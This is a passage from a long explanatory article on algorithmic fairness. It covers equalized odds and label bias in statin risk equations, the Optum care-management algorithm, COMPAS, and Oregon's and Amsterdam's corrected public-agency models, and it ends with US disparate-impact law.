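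A second experiment tested penalties of five strengths for violating equalized odds. The strongest penalties nearly eliminated the differences in error rates but reduced net benefit for every racial and ethnic group. Scores bunched around the average risk, much as in the heart studies. Weak penalties did little or no harm and may have raised net benefit slightly at the 20 percent cut-off. The unpenalized model had slightly overestimated risk, and a weak penalty happened to improve calibration.

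Strong penalties reduced net benefit mostly through miscalibration. When Pfohl and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs to correct for it, they recovered most of the lost benefit, but the error rates became at least as unequal as in the ordinary model. Even then, no penalized model gave any group more net benefit than the ordinary one.

These results depend heavily on statistical correction. More than 80 percent of the patients had no recorded event before they died, left their insurance plan or started a statin within the ten-year period, so the researchers gave extra weight to similar patients whose outcomes they knew. The net benefit figures also assume that a statin works equally well in every group.

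The ordinary model's error rates show why equalizing them can be a bad idea here. Black patients had the highest event rate, 13.6 percent, and the highest true and false positive rates. Asian patients had the lowest of all three, with an event rate of 8.3 percent, so they are the worst-off group by true positive rate. Lowering their threshold would raise that rate, but if the scores are calibrated, every newly treated patient would have a risk below 7.5 percent and could expect more harm than benefit. Raising the threshold for Black patients would deny statins to people who would benefit. With a calibrated score and the right cut-off, both steps therefore harm the patients they affect, whereas in the cancer example the first step helped the worst-off group and only the second was leveling down.

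### When the argument fails

That conclusion holds only if the cut-off is right for each group. The 2019 guideline assumes that statins lower risk by the same proportion in all of them. If they lowered it by only 20 percent in one group and did the same harm, the break-even risk there would be 2.1/0.20, or about 10 percent. Doctors should then use a higher cut-off for that group. Foryciarz and colleagues warn that the usual assumptions often ignore how people's living conditions affect treatment. Differences in benefit would justify a separate cut-off for each group, but there is no reason to expect cut-offs based on benefit to equalize error rates.

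The cut-off is also open to dispute for all patients. The committee compared how many patients doctors must treat to prevent one cardiovascular event with how many they must treat to cause one extra case of diabetes. Foryciarz and colleagues calculate that, if both outcomes were equally bad, the benefits and harms would balance at a risk of about 2.5 percent for a moderate-intensity statin and about 6 percent for a high-intensity one. The committee considered a heart attack or stroke worse than diabetes, which would lower these figures, but it never said how much worse. It chose 7.5 percent by expert judgment. Someone who thinks treatment is worthwhile at 3 percent would see a benefit in many of the treatments that the calculations above count as harmful.

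A biased outcome record is a more serious problem because it undermines calibration. In the insurance data, an event counts only if someone recorded a diagnosis code. If one group gets less care and has more unrecorded heart attacks, a model that seems calibrated will underestimate that group's risk, and recalibrating it against the same records won't help. Equalized odds also relies on those records, so it doesn't solve the problem. Pfohl and colleagues recommend checking calibration against another outcome that is less affected by the bias. They also exclude cases where a clinic can treat only a fixed number of people, because the clinic may then be unable to use the best cut-off.

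### New equations without race

The official equations in 2019, the Pooled Cohort Equations, had separate versions for Black and white women and men. The 2026 guideline replaced them with equations called PREVENT, which leave out race and add kidney function. PREVENT's developers feared that including race might suggest that racial differences in risk are biological, according to *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026). Doctors can instead add a measure of deprivation based on the patient's zip code.

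The cut-offs changed as well. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton) says doctors should now recommend treatment from a ten-year risk of 5 percent and may reasonably offer it from 3 percent. For some younger adults with a lower ten-year risk, a thirty-year risk of at least 10 percent is also enough. The *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (Guideline Central, 2026) reports that PREVENT's estimates are about 40 to 50 percent lower than those from the old equations, and that trials found a net benefit from statins at event rates of 3 percent and above.

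In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) estimated that under the stricter standard, the share of adults taking or recommended a statin falls by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults and 1.5 points among white adults. Under the looser standard, it rises by 6.2 points among Black adults and 12.5 points among white adults. They think the likely reason for the difference is that the new equations leave out race, while the old ones gave Black adults a higher baseline risk. Black adults also have higher cardiovascular death rates than white adults and already get statins less often at the same level of risk.

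Whether this is unfair depends on which equations estimated Black patients' risk correctly, and the evidence is mixed. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* (2025), a study of about 298,000 patients, found that the old equations overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT was well calibrated in nearly all of them. If that holds generally, many of the Black adults who lost a statin recommendation had a lower risk than their old score implied.

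But Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026), in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, review other studies in which PREVENT underestimated Black patients' risk. Among 2.5 million veterans, recalibration only partly corrected this. Harris and colleagues suspect the cause is how PREVENT accounts for people who die of something else before having a cardiovascular event. It puts all those deaths in one category, although deaths from overdose, suicide and injury are more common in some populations than in the one used to build PREVENT. Recalibration can shift or stretch a group's scores, but it can't correct an error that changes with age, as this one would. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and note that some of the studies used a method that exaggerates how many events occurred. They recommend that health systems check PREVENT's calibration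 on their own patients, separately by race, insurance status and neighborhood deprivation, before adopting it.

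## Health-care costs as a stand-in for need: equal error rates on a biased label

Equalized odds compares people who have the same recorded outcome, so label bias can make the comparison misleading. In the best-known case, the records accurately showed how much each patient's health care cost, but the hospitals using them wanted to know how much care each patient needed.

### The care program

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programs are expensive, health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one at a large academic hospital. Healthcare Finance News identified the algorithm as an Optum product. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to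 about 200 million Americans a year.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was in the top 3 percent. It asked doctors to consider enrolling the other patients in the top 45 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and health.

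The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, average costs in the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic identification, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia were also more severe.

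The health system spent, on average, $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but people with less money can still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Distrust and discrimination may also contribute. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers assigned them to a Black doctor.

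Equalized odds measured against cost can miss this problem. An algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would satisfy equalized odds but still pass over Black patients who were as sick as the white patients it flagged. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

### Changing the label

Researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores.

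| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Some white patients would lose their places, but the program would serve the same number of people, and they would be sicker on average, so this isn't leveling down.

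A larger rise in the same study, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the share of Black patients above the cut-off, comes from a simulation rather than a new label. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation shows how large the bias was, but it relies on knowing how sick each patient turned out to be.

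The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They kept the same data and training process, still left out race and added no fairness constraint.

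Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 29.2 percent if the patients with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

A better label isn't always easy to find. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, discuss models that help doctors decide whom to screen for lung cancer. Some predict who will get the disease, while another predicts how many years of life screening would add. Added years are closer to what screening is for, but Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, partly because of income and where they live. A model that predicts added years could give them lower priority because of those disadvantages.

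A label can also be too narrow. An early heart risk score predicted only coronary heart disease and left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The PREVENT equations can predict both.

Coots and colleagues treat label bias and unequal error rates as separate problems. They recommend asking how a proposed label might mismeasure the outcome, especially for people with less access to care. For diabetes, a label that adds blood tests to past diagnoses largely avoids the problem of unrecorded cases found in the statin data.

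The affected group may not be one that auditors usually check. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. The hospital's data didn't record circulatory failure directly, so the developers defined it by low blood pressure and high blood lactate. This definition can fail for neurological patients, because doctors give them drugs to keep their blood pressure up. An audit by age and sex alone could easily miss the problem.

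### When half of one group's cases go unrecorded

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom need extra care. The record is correct for group A, but in group B it lists only 100 of the 200 people in need. A hospital is choosing between a "claims model", which uses only insurance claims, and a "survey model", which also uses a health survey of everyone in both groups.

In group A, both models flag 160 of the 200 people in need and 80 of the 800 others, so the true positive rate is 80 percent and the false positive rate is 10 percent. They differ only in group B:

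| Group B | Claims model | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Unrecorded cases flagged | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| People not in need flagged | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| True positive rate on the record | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate on the record | 10% | 17.8% |
| Actual true positive rate | 45% | 80% |
| Actual false positive rate | 10% | 10% |

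The claims model satisfies equalized odds exactly when measured against recorded need, but it misses 110 of the 200 people in group B who actually need care. This could happen if the people whose need goes unrecorded rarely see a doctor, so that their claims look like those of healthy people.

The survey model finds most of these people and satisfies equalized odds when measured against actual need, but it fails when measured against the record. Measured against the record, its false positives include the 80 people it finds whose need went unrecorded, along with the 80 who don't need care. An auditor who had only the record would approve the claims model and reject the survey model.

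Enforcing equalized odds on the record could then do harm. For example, a developer could keep the survey model's decisions for group B and raise the false positive rate in group A to 17.8 percent. About 62 more people in group A would get care they don't need, and nobody in group B would benefit. To avoid this, someone has to check the record against a better source, as a radiologist did with the chest X-ray labels.

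In the survey model, recorded and unrecorded cases are equally likely to be flagged. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* has a general result for such cases. If the record misses true cases at random, the true positive rate on the record is correct, but the false positive rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{record}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{FPR} + \rho\,\mathrm{TPR}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of recorded negatives who are really cases. In the example, $\rho$ is 100/900, which gives 17.8 percent. Random omissions therefore don't affect a test of equal opportunity, but they can make a classifier fail equalized odds.

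### Arrests as a record of crime

Courts have a similar problem, because arrest records leave out crimes that police never connect to anyone. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* examines how much such omissions could change the findings about COMPAS. For simplicity, its main analysis assumes that the records are complete for Black defendants and that nobody was wrongly arrested. Let $u$ be the share of white defendants who reoffended without an arrest. If $f$ is the share whom COMPAS flagged and who had no new arrest, and $n$ is the share whom it didn't flag and who had no new arrest, then the actual false positive rate must satisfy

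$$\frac{f-u}{f+n-u} \;\le\; \mathrm{FPR} \;\le\; \frac{f}{f+n-u}$$

The rate is lowest if COMPAS flagged all the undetected reoffenders and highest if it flagged none. Similar formulas apply to the other measures. The table uses ProPublica's counts and sets $u$ at 12 percent, a value that would make the two groups' reoffending rates about equal.

| | White defendants, by arrests | White defendants, if another 12% reoffended | Black defendants |
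|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5–29% | 45% |
| Share of reoffenders not flagged | 48% | 37–60% | 28% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 59% | 59–94% | 63% |

Even this much undetected crime could not close either gap in error rates. The paper also proves that at least one of the two gaps is as large as it appears or larger, no matter how many white reoffenders escaped arrest.

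Northpointe's defense, that a flag meant about the same thing for both groups, is much more fragile. If there were 12 percent more white reoffenders than were recorded, a flag could be far more reliable for white defendants. Even fewer errors could make the claim that individual scores are calibrated false. If 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without an arrest, a standard statistical test would no longer find the scores equally calibrated. Thirty would be enough if they were spread over three scores.

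Label error can also make a model look biased. In Pennsylvania sentencing data, a risk model seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. This could be entirely due to 1,001 white reoffenders escaping arrest, about 7 percent of all white reoffenders in the data.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to models trained on 14 common datasets to satisfy different fairness criteria. Even small measurement errors could, in the worst case, make the original fairness results meaningless. As with COMPAS, measures of how reliable a flag is were more sensitive to biased outcomes than error rates. Equalized odds was more sensitive than either error rate alone, because it depends on the larger of the two gaps. Demographic parity was more robust because it doesn't use outcomes.

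### When a constraint corrects the record

These results suggest fixing the record before enforcing a fairness constraint. But when a developer can't fix it, a constraint may make the model more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that under certain kinds of bias, enforcing equal opportunity on the biased record produces the best possible classifier for the true outcomes.

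Suppose an employer trains a model on a hiring committee's past ratings. The committee rated applicants from group A correctly but marked a random half of the qualified applicants from group B as unqualified. Suppose also that in each group, 90 of every 100 applicants the best classifier would accept are really qualified.

In group B, only 45 of those 100 are rated as qualified. A model trained for accuracy would therefore reject them all, along with everyone else in group B. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A. For every 100 such applicants in each group, rejecting everyone would avoid 10 apparent errors in group B but add 80 in group A. So unless group B is more than eight times as large as group A, the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity is the best classifier for the true outcomes.

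More generally, let $r$ be group B's share of the population, $\eta$ the error rate of the best classifier, and $\nu$ the share of group B's true positives recorded as negatives. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\bigl((1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta\bigr) > 0$$

If group B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time, this holds for any $\nu$ below 1. The constraint then helps group B, which has the lower true positive rate, and makes nobody in group A worse off. It also increases accuracy, although a test against the biased ratings would show a decrease.

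Equalized odds doesn't work here because it rules out the best classifier. That classifier accepts qualified applicants from group B whom the committee marked as unqualified, so its false positive rate on the record appears higher for that group. Blum and Stangl found that equalized odds does work for a different kind of bias, in which some of group B's true positives are missing from the data rather than mislabeled as negatives. Both error rates on the record are then correct.

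They also considered giving more weight to group B's recorded positives until the groups appear to have the same base rate. Reweighting works when either kind of bias occurs alone, but it can fail when both occur together, even in cases where equal opportunity succeeds.

The proof assumes that:

- the groups have equal base rates, and the best classifier has the same error rate in both;
- the best classifier's errors are random;
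- the record is correct for group A;
- the record misses group B's true positives at random, whatever their other characteristics;
- there is unlimited data.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relaxed some of these assumptions. They allowed the best classifier to be wrong more often about some people than others. They also proved a version of the result for any data distribution, provided that the best classifier is robust and already satisfies equal opportunity on the true outcomes. The second condition is hard to avoid because enforcing equal opportunity rules out a best classifier that violates it, however accurate the recorded outcomes are.

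A test on the COMPAS data gives some evidence that constraints can help when the record is biased. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* compared two models built to satisfy equal opportunity with two unconstrained models. All four flagged about 30 percent of defendants. No pattern of undetected white reoffending up to 20 percent could make the unconstrained models' actual error rates equal. For the constrained models, equality became possible at about 8 percent. But this shows only that the error rates could be equal. Whether they are depends on which reoffenders escaped arrest.

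The assumptions are probably most plausible in the hiring example. A biased committee might mark down applicants from one group without much regard to their other qualities, and an employer might have good reason to think both groups are equally qualified. They fit drug arrests less well. Rates of drug use may be similar across groups, but police are more likely to miss drug users in neighborhoods they rarely patrol, so the omissions aren't random.

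The care program is the worst fit. Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.2, so their needs were not equal. The patients whose needs the cost records understate most are also likely to be those who see doctors least, so their claims contain little information a model could use to identify them. If a developer enforced equal opportunity on those records, the model could still miss these patients, as the claims model did in group B.

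## Oregon and Amsterdam: public agencies that corrected their models

Oregon's child-welfare agency and the city of Amsterdam both found unequal error rates in their models and tried to correct the disparities before relying on the models. Oregon used group-specific thresholds to enforce equalized odds as far as it could. Amsterdam changed its training data to equalize a related measure, then found new gaps when it tried the model on live welfare applications.

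### Oregon: which children can go home

After Oregon takes children into care, caseworkers have to decide whether the children can safely return to their parents. In *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, Purdy and Glass (2020) describe a model they built at the state's Department of Human Services to help with this decision. It predicts whether a child who goes home will be back in care within a year, which happened in 17 percent of past cases. The model uses more than 500 facts from child-welfare records, such as earlier placements and reports of abuse. Three thresholds turn its predictions into a risk score from 1 to 4.

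The table shows the error rates at the middle threshold, where a "positive" is a child with a score of 3 or 4. Before the correction, this threshold was a predicted risk of 12.75 percent for everyone.

| Group | Base rate | New threshold | False positive rate, before and after | True positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.7% | 14.6% | 34.0%, 29.4% | 64.8%, 61.7% |
| Native American | 19.7% | 13.5% | 31.0%, 28.7% | 67.5%, 65.7% |
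| White | 17.3% | 12.4% | 27.9%, 28.7% | 61.0%, 61.9% |
| Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian | 14.1% | 11.0% | 20.6%, 25.2% | 61.9%, 67.6% |

Black children had the highest false positive rate of any group, and the correction lowered it. Among 1,000 Black children who went home, it would cause about 36 fewer false alarms but miss about 6 more returns that failed. In the Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian group, it would cause about 40 more false alarms and miss about 8 fewer failures. Each group got fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, so neither change is simply leveling down. But among the four groups, Black children replaced white children as the one with the lowest true positive rate.

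### How Oregon chose the thresholds

To measure the gap, Purdy and Glass compared every pair of groups on both false positive and false negative rates. They divided the lower rate by the higher one each time and kept the smallest ratio, $R$. A value of 1 means that all groups have the same error rates. A computer then searched for the group-specific thresholds that minimize

$$(1-w)(1-R) + w\Delta$$

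where $\Delta$ is the share of children whose score changes, a rough stand-in for lost accuracy. The weight $w$ sets how strongly the search resists changing scores.

Suppose new thresholds would raise $R$ from 0.61 to 0.82 and change 5 percent of scores. If $w$ is 0.23, the total falls from 0.30 to 0.15, so the search selects the new thresholds. If $w$ is 0.9, the total rises from 0.039 to 0.063, so the search keeps the old ones.

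Purdy and Glass tried 101 values of $w$, each on 200 random samples that included only one return home per child. They could get the most equal error rates by changing fewer than 5 percent of scores, so they chose the thresholds that produced those rates. At the three thresholds, $R$ rose from 0.68 to 0.83, from 0.61 to 0.82, and from 0.59 to 0.87. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point at the two lower thresholds and stayed at 83 percent at the highest. The 83 percent means little, because a model that flagged nobody would be right just as often.

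The results may be optimistic because Purdy and Glass chose and tested the thresholds on the same records. They are less concerned about fitting the thresholds too closely to a sample because the records cover every return home in the period. But the agency meant to use the thresholds on future children, whose cases weren't in the records.

### The choices behind the correction

Purdy and Glass describe their choices as difficult and unavoidable. They had too few children in some groups to estimate error rates, so they merged groups with similar base rates. This is why Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian children share one row in the table. If the model did much worse for Pacific Islander children, the combined figures might not show it.

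A work group that included caseworkers, managers and current and former foster youth helped choose equalized odds. It rejected equal opportunity because going home is best for some children and staying in care is best for others, so both kinds of error mattered. It also refused to let chance decide any child's score, which ruled out the randomization that exact equalized odds usually requires.

The correction made the same score mean different things in different groups, as expected from the impossibility results. Purdy and Glass acknowledge that this could tempt caseworkers to consider race when reading a score, and they rely on training to prevent it. They also point out that leaving the model uncorrected would still mean choosing between fairness measures.

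### What happened to Oregon's tools

The agency piloted the reunification model but paused it because of inadequate data. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, reported for the Associated Press that the agency did not expect to restart it soon.

Oregon used a related tool, Safety at Screening, more widely. It helped hotline workers decide which reports of abuse to investigate, partly by predicting whether the state would remove a child from home within two years. Eleven workers started using it in December 2018. By July 2019, about 90 percent of statewide hotline workers had been trained and were using it, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*.

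The agency had also corrected this tool with group-specific thresholds. In a 2019 report, Oregon DHS wrote that the false positive rate for Native American children, the highest of any group, fell from 34 to 27 percent. Black children had started with the lowest rate, so the same kind of correction that lowered their rate in the reunification model raised it here, from 15 to 21 percent. The corrected tool also identified more of the Black children whom the state later removed, 71 percent instead of 64. Overall accuracy fell from 81 to 79 percent.

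Oregon stopped using the screening tool at the end of June 2022. The department told staff that the change would reduce disparities in which families it investigated. A spokesman said the tool wouldn't work with the state's new screening process, but Ho and Burke report that he declined to describe any disparities that had influenced the decision. The announcement came weeks after an Associated Press review found that the Pennsylvania tool that inspired Oregon's had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation when it was first in use. Senator Ron Wyden had also raised concerns about racial bias. These events don't establish whether Oregon's correction had failed.

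### Amsterdam: which welfare applications to investigate

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and it can delay payments to people who did nothing wrong. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any previous benefits, but not their sex, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave journalists unusual access to the system. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes tests that the journalists designed and the city ran on its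 own data.

Amsterdam did not try to satisfy equalized odds. It wanted to equalize the "false positive share", which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group. The false positive rate divides the same number by only the people who should not have been flagged. If $p$ is the group's base rate,

$$\text{false positive share} = (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

The figures below are for the first version of the model. The base rates and true positive rates follow from the numbers Lighthouse Reports published.

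| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| True positive rate | 44% | 59% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but their false positive rate was 70 percent higher. If the city had lowered their false positive share to 13.7 percent, their false positive rate would still have been about 34 percent, compared with 26 percent for Dutch applicants. The same false positive share can mean a higher risk for innocent people in the group with the higher base rate, because a smaller proportion of that group is innocent. The city's measure also excludes true positive rates, so it can't show whether the model misses more cases in one group.

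The city chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measure is also more practical than equalized odds, because a city can calculate it by investigating only the people it flagged. Both rates in equalized odds also depend on the true outcomes of people the city did not flag.

### The correction and the pilot

In its first tests, Smart Check was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

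The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other applicants, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and being labeled as deserving investigation, so the retrained model was less likely to treat traits associated with that nationality as warning signs.

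After the correction, applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities had almost the same false positive share. The city had not tried to correct any other gap, and the one between men and women remained. The gap in false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

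Lighthouse Reports also found that the reliability of flags came to differ more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It overstates the case by describing such a trade-off as mathematically guaranteed. When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't fully equalize both error rates and the reliability of flags, but a correction can sometimes improve several measures at once. Oregon's correction made both the error rates and the shares of children flagged more similar across groups.

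The city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, while the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch government's entry for the model, dates it to April through July.) The results were disappointing:

- Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.
- Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.
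- The model increased the number of investigations, when it was supposed to reduce it.
- Its flags were hardly more likely than caseworkers' to identify a real problem, although earlier tests had suggested a 20 percent improvement in accuracy.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". The project manager had wanted perhaps another year to improve the model. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

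Ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought this avoided the question of how to make those decisions fairer. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but, as of 2025, had postponed it several times. Welfare recipients on the city's advisory council had opposed both the existing process, which they said they had long considered discriminatory, and the algorithm. They said that using an algorithm on all applicants was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

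### Why equality on test data can fail in use

Some of the new gaps in Amsterdam could have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a rate 22 percent higher for women. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1 percentage point in women's favor to 5 points against them. If the rates were 20 percent for men and 24.4 percent for women, the interval would just exclude zero. Estimates for smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, would be even less certain.

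The applicants may also have differed from those in the test data. Equalized odds can still hold when base rates change, as Parikh and colleagues showed for different hospitals. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove the same for changes over time in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, provided that within each group, people with a given outcome have the same mix of characteristics as before. Measures that depend on the base rate, such as positive predictive value, generally don't stay the same when base rates change.

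Amsterdam's measure also depends on the base rate, so it lacks this protection. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients. In the earlier example, both groups have a false positive share of 13.7 percent, but the false positive rate is 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch applicants. If both base rates fell to 7 percent, the shares would be about 32 and 24 percent. Non-Dutch applicants would then be worse off, but in the pilot Dutch applicants were worse off, so a fall in base rates probably doesn't explain the reversal.

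Another possible cause is that the training data included only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 honest applicants, including 200 with unusual paperwork. In each group, a model flags half of those 200 and 5 percent of the other 800, so its false positive rate is 14 percent in both. In the past, caseworkers investigated 100 honest applicants with unusual paperwork from each group. They also investigated 100 with ordinary paperwork from group A and 300 from group B.

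The false positive rate among people who were investigated is 27.5 percent in group A and about 16 percent in group B. If a developer adjusted the model to equalize these measured rates, the true rates would differ, probably to group B's disadvantage. Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam, where caseworkers had more often investigated Dutch applicants without good reason. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the city also found bias against non-Dutch applicants when it tested the first model on recent applications.

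Oregon's reunification model had a similar problem. It was trained only on children who had gone home, but the agency wanted to use it for all children who had been in care for 90 days. Only 36 percent of those children go home within the next year. Nobody can know what would have happened to the others if they had gone home, so the agency couldn't check whether the error rates were equal for everyone the model would score.

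### What people do with the predictions

A model with equal error rates can still lead to unequal decisions. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20 percent of honest people in two groups, but staff investigate 80 percent of flagged people in one group and 60 percent in the other. Then 16 percent of honest people in the first group are investigated, compared with 12 percent in the second. Oregon showed hotline workers four broad scores instead of exact risks, partly to keep them from applying their own thresholds to different groups.

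In Amsterdam, an enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation. A second officer investigated it, and another employee made the final decision. The city acknowledged that judgments about what deserved investigation were partly subjective, so the pilot's apparent errors depended on human judgment as well as the model. They also followed the pattern the city had found among caseworkers, with more mistakes affecting women and Dutch nationals.

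An audit of Barcelona's public employment agency is further evidence that a model is only part of such a system. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Staff chose search terms, used a commercial platform to find candidates, and then selected a shortlist by hand. Nobody outside the platform's maker could see how it matched people to jobs.

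The overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. But for jobs with mid-level salaries, women's chance of being shortlisted was 79 percent of men's. The gap in shortlisting also narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022. The audit measured selection rates and had no data on candidates' qualifications, so it can't establish whether equally qualified people had equal chances. But the variation across salary levels and years shows that one overall figure from one year is weak evidence of how a system treats people.

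### Group-specific thresholds in US law

Oregon's thresholds explicitly depended on race. A Black child with a predicted risk of 14 percent would get a score of 2, while a white child with a predicted risk of 13 percent would get a 3. In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about diploma and test requirements that kept Black workers out of better jobs.

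A classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still fail the usual test for disparate impact, even though equalized odds is sometimes presented as a way to avoid it. The test compares selection rates. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a group's rate as a warning sign if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate, a figure Galdón-Clavell considers a benchmark rather than a legal verdict. In the opening example of groups A and B, the classifier satisfies equalized odds but flags 45 percent of one group and 24 percent of the other. If a flag meant being hired, the ratio would be 53 percent and the employer would fail the test.

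Laws against disparate treatment are a more direct obstacle to group-specific thresholds:

- **Government agencies.** The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause requires a compelling reason for treating people differently by race, and a method narrowly fitted to that reason. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court applied this standard strictly and rejected race-conscious university admissions.
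- **Employers.** The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
- **Lenders.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations bar lenders from using race to judge creditworthiness. Outside mortgages, lenders generally can't even ask about it. An ordinary lender therefore couldn't use the race-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues calculated, although the law has an exception for some special credit programs.

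Oregon's Native American group is a partial exception. It included children covered by the Indian Child Welfare Act, and Purdy and Glass note that this coverage is a federal status rather than a race. The Supreme Court has treated some preferences for members of recognized tribes as political rather than racial. But Oregon's group also included children identified by race alone, so that argument wouldn't apply to everyone in the group.

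In April 2025, an executive order from President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to start repealing some of them. In December 2025, the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. The order can't repeal a law, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. But an organization that uses group-specific thresholds now has less to gain from federal regulators and still risks a claim of disparate treatment.

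### Arguments for and against legality

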